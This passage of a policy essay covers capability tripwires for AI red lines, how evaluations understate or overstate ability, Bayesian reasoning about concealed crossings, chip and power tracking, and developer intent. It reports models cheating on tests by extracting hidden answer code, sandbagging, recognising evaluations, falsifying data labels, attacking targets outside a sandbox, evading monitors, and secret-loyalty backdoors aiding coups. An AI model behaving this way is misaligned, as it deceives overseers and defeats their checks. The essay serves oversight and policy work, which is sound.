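The rival state's tripwire is useless, since frontier models passed the 27-minute mark long ago. A state in that position would have to respond much faster or watch for something other than capability, such as the construction of a very large data centre.

The formula also assumes steady growth. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the doubling time may shrink during the months the margin has to cover. With a doubling time of 2 months, the tripwire in the original example would be 3.5 hours. Capability can also rise without a new model, when engineers give an existing one better tools or more computing time per task. A regulator that tests only new models would miss these gains, so it should test at regular intervals.

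### How far tests understate ability

The factor of 2 is invented, and there is evidence that the real one can be much larger. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined how scores change when a model may use more tokens on each task. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. (AISI counts a task length as within reach at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's.) A regulator relying on the smaller budget would have needed a factor of 7, which would lower the example's tripwire to 2.4 hours.

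Small token budgets distort test results most near a demanding red line. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. No model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

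Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with the larger token budget, so a regulator that tests with a small budget will underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. If the example's four-month doubling time came from small-budget tests, the real figure might be 2.5 months. The tripwire would then fall from 8.4 hours to 5, even if the factor stayed at 2.

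The understatement varies by field. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Testers can get some idea of the factor by trying several budgets. If the score is still rising when the largest budget runs out, it is only a lower bound.

Tests can overstate ability too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that appear to complete a difficult task but have actually exploited a flaw in it. The understatement factor for such a test could be below 1, but confirming this requires working out how the model got its answers.

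### Where the tests run out

The tripwire in the example would already have fired. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, above both 8.4 and 6.1 hours. If the factor of 2 also applied to METR's tests, the model's real horizon was about 24 hours, and the best models would have reached the 40-hour line about three months later, in May. A regulator that needed two months to respond would have been ready in April.

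But METR's tests could not have confirmed the crossing in May. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the tests understate a model's time horizon by a factor of 2, a model at the 40-hour line would score 20 hours, which is above that limit.

METR (2026) ran into this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats cheating attempts.

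| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Above the 8.4-hour tripwire? | Above the 40-hour line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Yes | Yes |

All three estimates are above the tripwire, but only some are above the line. METR considers none of them robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures. METR also cautions against treating its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

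Hacking tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, OpenAI's newer model, succeeded every time at short challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a better model could not score higher. Longer scenarios still separate the models, with an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra has already succeeded at least once in nine of the ten.

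A government can choose a red line that no current test can measure, as long as current tests can measure the tripwire. It should also commission harder tests early, because it will need them before models reach the top of the current tests' range.

### Screening tests and limit evals

Karnofsky proposes deciding in advance on a "limit eval", the most demanding evaluation of a capability that somebody could in principle run within a year or so and use for a decision. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through laboratory work about as difficult as making such a weapon, but with a pathogen that cannot spread between people. For hacking, specialists like those in a modest state's programme would use the model to try to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. As a precedent, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked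 physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

Running the limit eval on every version of every model is impractical, so testers usually rely on simpler screening tests for an ability a model would need to pass it. For example, a model that cannot answer written questions about growing a virus probably cannot coach an amateur through the work. Failing the screening test is therefore evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, provided it had enough tokens and was really trying. Passing shows much less, since many people who could answer the questions would still be very bad at teaching the laboratory work.

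As models improve, they pass the tests that are easy to run, so those tests no longer provide reassurance and the tester has to run something closer to the limit eval. A model that passes that too may still lack the capability, because a controlled test differs from the real world. But no practical test remains that could show whether the model has it, so Karnofsky argues that decision-makers should act as if there is a strong possibility that it does.

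A limit eval could take months, because it involves recruiting amateurs and giving them time in a laboratory. If the regulator won't act without the result, it has to add those months to its response time. In the example, a two-month limit eval would lower the tripwire from 8.4 hours to 5.9. Preparations for the eval therefore need to begin while the screening tests still give clear results.

### Acting when nobody can rule a capability out

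Tests may show that a model has a capability or only fail to rule it out. METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol an interval of 5 to 40 hours. With the line at 40 hours, a regulator that needs proof of a crossing could not act, because nearly the whole interval lies below the line, but one that must act unless it can rule out a crossing would have to, because the interval reaches 40. Whoever writes the tripwire should specify which standard applies, and whether to compare the line with the best estimate or with one end of the interval.

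OpenAI has acted on the weaker finding more than once. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, according to the model's system card. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

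OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's internal precautions. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and restricted access to them. It monitored all work in which Astra could use tools, paused any that did not meet the new rules, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, and the release began two days later. Critical means that the model, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

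If OpenAI had waited for the firmer finding, it would have added the controls up to 25 days later, for a model that may have had the capability all along. That gain is worthwhile but much shorter than the five months the example allows for testing and response. OpenAI had also introduced an earlier set of controls only after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

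Anthropic made a different kind of judgement about its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the company stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The companies were assessing different dangers under different rules, so one decision does not show that the other was wrong. But a developer that acts only when it judges a threshold crossed will act later than one that acts whenever it cannot rule the crossing out.

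A weakness of the stricter standard is that it depends on the quality of the tests. A developer with poor tests cannot rule anything out, so it would have to take precautions even with harmless models. Deliberately weak tests are also a loophole, as they are for any line on capability. The rule therefore needs a minimum standard for tests. AISI is working on part of one, a minimum compute budget set at the point where more computation no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

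### Models that recognise tests

Current models can often tell when they are being tested, and a model that holds back will get a capability score that is too low. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which records the group's work on deception by AI models, reports evidence that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed. OpenAI found that Astra can do this undetected when instructed to, although that does not mean it does so unprompted. A larger token budget will not correct the score of a model that is failing on purpose.

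Models' ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem when the tests measure conduct, because a model may behave well only while it believes someone is watching. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card that Ivanov quotes in a forum post, Apollo had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

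Apollo reached a similar conclusion after testing Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. According to its findings in OpenAI's system card, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence that the model is either aligned or misaligned.

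AISI had to interpret bad behaviour in its tests of Astra, which set the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Summarising the results on its blog, AISI said that Astra does this more often than previous OpenAI models.

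Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it, but AISI could not establish how far these suspicions affected its behaviour. If the model attacks only when it correctly reasons that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. However, AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits, so a model that believes it is in a test can still do real damage.

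OpenAI ran simulations that replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and tried to correct for the models recognising that they were being tested. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. This is mildly reassuring, but the method excludes only tasks in which a model put that awareness into words.

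METR warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A good result can mean that a model has improved or that it has become better at passing tests, so a tripwire should depend mainly on the tasks a model completes. A model can hide a skill, but it can't complete a hard task without having the skill or cheating, and a careful tester has some chance of catching the cheating.

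### Whether anyone would obey an early tripwire

One objection to wide margins is that the alarm will go off too often for people to take it seriously. If the tests in the example were accurate, a model would reach the tripwire nine months before the line. Five of those months allow for delays, and the other four allow for an understatement that did not exist. During that time the developer might release another model or two without disaster, which would give its staff good reason to doubt the next alarm. Competing developers might also set off the tripwire within a few months of one another, in which case the tripwire would not help a regulator identify the dangerous project.

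The exact figure is also hard to defend. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify how their systems are likely to fail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the same is not true of frontier AI, because the systems have general abilities and work in open-ended environments. A company that has to stop at 8.4 hours can fairly ask why the limit isn't 12, and the regulator would have to admit that its understatement factor is partly a guess.

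A late response can be very hard to repair, which is a reason to set a wide margin. A regulator that acts two months too early can let the work resume, though the false alarm will have wasted money and damaged goodwill. If it acts two months too late, it will face a model with a real horizon of 57 hours, possibly already in wide use. Uncertainty about the factor is another reason for caution, since AISI's results suggest that 2 may be far too low.

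The complaint is strongest when a tripwire stops all work, and a regulator can avoid that by using two. In the example, a model that reaches 8.4 hours would trigger monthly tests with large token budgets, and the developer would have to prepare the safeguards and procedures for a halt while research continued. With monthly tests and a response time of two weeks, the margin falls to 2.6, so the tripwire for the halt itself can sit at 15.4 hours. Models would take about three and a half months to get from the first tripwire to the second, so the developer would have that long to prepare. OpenAI's treatment of Astra was similar. The company tightened its controls because a Critical rating was possible, and paused only the work that did not comply.

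This arrangement works only if the preparations actually shorten the developer's response time. If the developer still needs two months to respond when a model reaches 15.4 hours, the halt will come too late, and the second tripwire should have been at 11.9 hours. The regulator could test this beforehand with a drill and lower the tripwire if the drill takes too long. It has little room to raise the tripwire, because 15.4 hours is already close to the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure.

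## Estimating whether the line has been crossed

A tripwire depends on honest reporting, and a developer that has crossed a line may not report honestly. A regulator or a foreign government then has to work from other evidence, such as an auditor's findings, an employee's complaint or a satellite picture of a data centre. Any of these could have an innocent explanation. Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change the probability that the line has been crossed.

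### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 2% probability means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the developer has crossed the line, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer has not. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

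Suppose developers have crossed the line in 2% of comparable cases. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The regulator has a monitor, a program that searches computing logs for forbidden work. It catches 90% of crossings and wrongly flags 5% of innocent cases, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. A flag therefore raises the odds of a crossing from 1/49 to 18/49, a probability of about 27%.

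After an alarm, the probability of a crossing is only 27%, even though the monitor catches nine crossings in ten. Innocent cases are so much more common that the 5% of them that trigger false alarms outnumber the crossings the monitor catches. Suppose the regulator also finds an unexplained purchase of chips, a sign that appears in 70% of crossings and 10% of innocent cases. If this sign is independent of the first, its likelihood ratio of 7 raises the odds from 18/49 to 126/49 and the probability to 72%. Counting cases gives the same result: among 10,000 cases, 200 of them crossings, both signs would be expected in 126 crossings and 49 innocent cases.

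| | Crossed | Not crossed | Share that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| The monitor raises a flag | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| The chip purchase turns up as well | 126 | 49 | 72% |

The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the monitor raises no flag, the probability falls from 2% to about 0.2%. If it raises a flag but a proper search finds no unexplained purchase, the probability falls from 27% to 11%.

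A regulator with money to improve the monitor should usually spend it on reducing false flags. If the monitor caught every crossing but still flagged 5% of innocent cases, a flag would raise the probability of a crossing only to 29%. If it still missed a tenth of crossings but flagged just 1% of innocent cases, a flag would raise that probability to 65%.

### Six sources of evidence

The times in this table are rough judgements, since they depend heavily on the law and the case.

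| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show | How quickly it arrives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's disclosures | Test scores, safety decisions, admissions | Anything the developer leaves out | Usually months | The developer |
| Licensed auditors | Whether records and models support the developer's claims | Work outside the agreed scope | Weeks to months | The regulator that licenses them, if the law guarantees access |
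| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models and everyday practice | Projects they may not enter | Days to the evaluators, months to the public | The developer, unless the law guarantees access |
| Whistleblowers | That a hidden project exists, and documents about it | A regular or complete picture | Unpredictable | The employee |
| Records of chips and power | Where large amounts of computing power are, and roughly how much | What the computers are doing | Days for cloud logs, months for shipments and construction | Cloud providers, chip makers, utilities, satellite operators |
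| State intelligence | Foreign projects and private communications | Much that the agency could reveal in public | Hours to years | The agency |

Disclosures are much stronger evidence when they count against the developer. A company that has not crossed a line has little reason to say that it has, so an admission has a very high likelihood ratio. A clean report has a ratio close to 1, because many developers that had crossed the line would publish one too. With invented figures, if 99% of innocent developers and 80% of those that had crossed the line would publish a clean report, seeing one lowers the probability that a developer has crossed it only from 2% to 1.6%.

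A developer can also give the wrong impression without saying anything false. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An outsider with only the public version could not have known how close the company was to a factor of 2.

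Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Part of the company's case rested on a staff survey, and METR thought its sample size, framing and question wording made the results poor evidence about the level of risk. This kind of review is useful even when the reviewer finds no dishonesty, because a regulator can see from it how little weight to give the original report.

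Auditors and embedded evaluators can check disclosures against the underlying records. According to an Associated Press story on WPXI, Amodei wants the law to require both. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would do the testing, and evaluators inside each company would have "employee-like access". An auditor generally examines what the law or a contract specifies, at an agreed time, whereas an evaluator who works in the building can notice that a project has changed its purpose or that staff have stopped following a procedure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. All four took part voluntarily. A company with something to hide might decline, so a licence is most useful when it includes a legal right of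 entry.

Whistleblowers can report work that the company has not shown to any auditor, and their documents may also contain evidence of its motives. A lack of reports is better evidence against a large concealed project than a small one. Suppose that each person who knows of a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year (again an invented figure). If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 92%, but if 50 know, it is only about 22%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues who have the same manager and own valuable shares in the company may not.

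### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn with a developer's cooperation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether any bottleneck was likely to slow it down.

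*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes the report at length. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 staff members. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3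 or 3. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If a red line had forbidden progress at more than twice the earlier rate, these results could not have established whether Anthropic had crossed it.

The access still made a difference because it let METR include three unreleased models, whose training had finished between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this is why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

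In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and because individual productivity differs from the speed of a whole company. Enthusiastic staff might well have given similar answers even if the company's pace had hardly changed, which would put the likelihood ratio close to 1.

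The public can check much less than METR could. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator that can protect secrets. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and thezvi supports the idea.

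Readers can't see the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's word, though METR was well placed to judge. Its conclusion is more credible because it could say publicly that the redactions affected its evidence, and because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities; an inspector with statutory powers could have insisted on the check.

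The findings also came late for an alarm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, capability would have almost doubled by then. Evaluators who see a possible crossing therefore need permission to alert a regulator at once, without waiting for a public report to be redacted and published.

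### Chips, power and intelligence

A government that suspects an undeclared project cannot send anyone inside to inspect it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide detection into monitoring chips in known facilities, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding existing chips in unknown places. They expect the third task to fail first, and the other two to remain feasible even if dangerous models come to need much less computing power. New chips are relatively easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need.

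Existing records are good but incomplete. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has located the buildings that house just 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A state with its own satellites, customs records and informants could presumably do better.

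Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, and notes that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 2.6 times as much computing power after two years. Whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip depend much less on a site's size, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

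Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. The same work suggests that measuring power draw might distinguish AI development from everyday use, and that regulators should look for implausible declarations, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Such a declaration wouldn't prove a violation, but it would give inspectors a reason to visit.

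Intelligence agencies can sometimes find out about the work itself by intercepting messages or recruiting someone on the project. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but also produce much more disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. The added noise would create more false signs that innocent projects have crossed the line, so a kind of sign that was once rarely false may become nearly worthless as evidence.

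Even a well-placed spy may be unable to tell whether a project has crossed a line on capability. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers themselves have trouble predicting what a model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to interpret their opinions from a distance. The essay criticises a proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects and use the threat to obtain inspections. MIRI argues that a state can't know when to carry out the threat until it has those inspections.

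### The chance of finding a concealed project

Few numerical estimates exist. The best known comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to succeed.

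This does not mean that observers would find more than 90% of covert projects. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a project had a 30% chance of staying hidden and a 30% chance of then progressing fast enough. Its chance of success would be 9%, but observers would find it only 70% of the time. The estimate also assumes the scenario's cooperation between governments, so it is of little use for judging a world without an agreement. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and reports substantial uncertainty and differing intuitions among team members.

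Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, also think large-scale cheating would be hard. Writing in Mint, they accept that a small training run on a single computer may be impossible to detect. But a model significantly beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the evader would have to deceive the world about them the whole time. Their argument assumes strict monitoring of chip production and a thorough census of existing chips. At the ratio given above, 200,000 H100s would draw about 200 megawatts, 20 times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. The argument is persuasive for the largest projects as long as they need that much hardware, but the professors concede that more efficient training methods could make cheating easier to hide.

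Forbidden research may not need a frontier-scale training run, so detecting it is a separate problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, including some for covert projects and others for organisations that have declared themselves. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, so a government cannot get a detection rate from it.

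Any detection rate also needs to specify a period of time. A 5% chance of discovery each month adds up to 46% over a year and 84% over three years, if each month's chance is independent of the others. An estimate for a ten-year agreement could therefore be far too optimistic for a government worried about the next six months. The later months may also add less than this calculation assumes, because a project that has survived a year of searching may be one that the available methods cannot detect.

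### When two signs share a source

The 72% in the example holds only if the chip purchase is independent of the flag, both among developers that have crossed the line and among those that haven't. In each group, the purchase must be as common in flagged cases as in unflagged ones. Otherwise the regulator has to work out the second likelihood ratio from flagged cases alone.

Suppose that both signs come from the same computing logs, and that a clerical error that causes a false flag often also makes it look as if new chips have arrived. Among flagged cases, the second sign then appears in 80% of crossings and 60% of innocent cases. Its likelihood ratio is 1.33 instead of 7, so it raises the probability of a crossing only from 27% to 33%. If the second sign merely repeats the first, as when one informant speaks to two agencies, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 27%. A regulator that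 still multiplied the odds by 7 would wrongly conclude that a crossing was much more likely than not.

This mistake is easy to make with real evidence. Dozens of news stories about METR's review all rest on that one review. METR's figure of 1.9 and Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 come from the same index, so a flaw in the index would affect both. Epoch AI makes two estimates of how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other from evidence of their resale. The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because some sources cover both the diversion and the resale of the same chips.

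Separate sources can also share an innocent explanation. A company that builds a data centre for ordinary customers buys many chips and uses a lot of electricity, so customs records and satellite pictures would agree even if the company had broken no rule. Before multiplying the ratios, an analyst should look for an innocent explanation for both signs. If one is plausible, the analyst should next collect evidence that it would not explain, such as testimony from someone who knows what the computers are running.

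### A base rate without any known crossings

The 2% base rate is the least supported number in the example. Developers have openly declared crossing their own thresholds, as OpenAI did with Astra, but no binding international red line exists, so there is no record of concealed crossings of one.

A regulator can estimate the probability that a developer has crossed the line even if no crossing is on record. Laplace's rule of succession does this by adding two imaginary projects to the record, one with a crossing and one without. If 40 comparable projects (an invented number) have produced no known crossing, the estimate is 1/42, or 2.4%. A common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% range at 3/40, or 7.5%. Both calculations assume that somebody would have noticed a crossing and that the earlier projects resemble the present one. If models from 2023 were too weak to cross the line, counting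 those projects makes the base rate too low. The regulator can improve the estimate by also considering how close the developer's last reliable test score was to the line.

Some people would start well below 2% because they think a large company rarely risks a deliberate breach. The starting point greatly affects the result.

| Base rate | After the flag | After both independent signs |
|---|---|---|
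| 0.1% | 1.8% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 39% |
| 2% | 27% | 72% |
| 7.5% | 59% | 91% |

The likelihood ratios are uncertain for much the same reason. Nobody can measure how often a monitor catches real crossings before any have happened, so the 90% would have to come from exercises with simulated crossings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, ran a three-week exercise inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the patches. A regulator that had relied on the system's supposed detection rate would have been overconfident.

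It is therefore better to give a decision-maker the whole range of probabilities than a single percentage. If the probability is high enough to justify a response at every plausible base rate, the disagreement over base rates doesn't matter. The threshold for a response depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. If the range includes probabilities both above and below that threshold, more evidence can settle the disagreement. A third independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 would take the person who started at 0.1% from 11% to 72%, and the person who started at 7.5% from 91% to over 99%.

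## Judging a developer's intentions

A regulator can be almost certain that a company has crossed a red line and still not know why. A test score or a chip purchase looks much the same whether the company planned to cross the line or never noticed that it had, so judging intent usually takes other evidence.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers have long had to draw these distinctions. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, separates four states of mind. The table applies them to a hypothetical rule that no AI system may copy itself onto outside computers without human approval.

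| State of mind | Meaning | In a company | In a state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer wants the forbidden result | Managers tell engineers to get a copy of the model running on servers abroad, out of the regulator's reach | A ministry orders a model that can spread through a rival's networks |
| Knowledge | It may not want the result but is practically certain of it | Engineers report that the model copies itself in nearly every long run, and managers carry on because a release is due | Officials know that the model keeps escaping its test network and accept this as the price of speed |
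| Recklessness | It is aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk, and takes it | Managers hear that the test network may have a hole, and start the run before anyone has checked | The director skips a security review to meet a political deadline |
| Negligence | It is unaware of a risk that a careful developer would have noticed | Nobody thinks to test whether the model can copy itself | Two units each assume that the other has disconnected the machines |

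Criminal lawyers usually use "intent" to mean purpose, or at most purpose and knowledge. A regulator has reason to include recklessness too, because a reckless developer is also aware of the danger, while a negligent one is not. In practice, a regulator will probably spend most of its time deciding whether a developer was reckless or negligent, which can depend on a single email. A manager who went ahead after an engineer warned her about a security hole in the network was reckless, but if the possibility occurred to nobody, the company was at most negligent.

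A company with thousands of employees has no single intention. An engineer may know something the chief executive does not, and one team may have a purpose that would horrify the rest. A workable approach is to judge the developer by what the people who could have stopped the work knew. Managers could get around this by arranging never to hear bad news. But English and American courts often treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, and a regulator could do the same to a developer that cancels a test because it expects a bad result.

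### A plan to seize power

The most alarming purpose a developer could have is to use AI to take control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines this possibility. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI systems that do the same work might not refuse, so a small group could seize power without those people's cooperation.

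They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. A few people could have exclusive access to models that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Or somebody could give a model a secret loyalty by training it to behave normally for users while covertly working for one person or group. If the model then helps train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. The culprit could be a chief executive, a handful of engineers or a foreign agent, so a secret loyalty does not prove that the company as a whole had a hostile purpose.

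A secret plan by a few insiders to use a developer's model for their own ends would leave signs, though many of them have ordinary explanations. A few executives might use a version of the model that never refuses a request, but safety testers need such versions too. A company might keep part of its training data from most of its staff, but it might also do this to prevent theft. It would be harder to explain why the company didn't log a particular group's use of the model, or why nobody outside that group could test the model for hidden loyalties, since a company worried about spies has good reason to welcome that test.

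Keeping the best model inside the company is a much weaker sign of bad intentions. Field and colleagues found that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while only a fifth expected public release. The researchers offered several innocent explanations. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage, ten the shortage of computing power, and six security or the risk that others would copy the model. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using the computing itself than by selling it to customers. But concentration of power was also among the concerns that participants raised most often, and a developer seeking power would have reason to keep its model internal too.

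### Whether to judge by capability or by intent

Intelligence analysts have argued about this problem since the early Cold War. J. David Singer, a political scientist, offered a formula in 1958, which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to a paper on disarmament:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because threat is the product of capability and intent, it disappears if either falls to zero. A hostile group with no computers is harmless, and so is a powerful ally. Singer was discussing ways to reduce capability, including transferring weapons to United Nations custody. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

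The formula is only as good as the evidence for each term, and analysts easily use the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a foreign project has a dangerous capability but knows nothing about its purpose (the numbers are invented). She reasons that nobody would build such a thing without meaning to use it, so she also puts hostile intent at 80% and gets a threat of 64%. If separate evidence suggested a 10% chance of hostile intent, the threat would be 8%, and most of her original estimate would have come from counting the capability twice.

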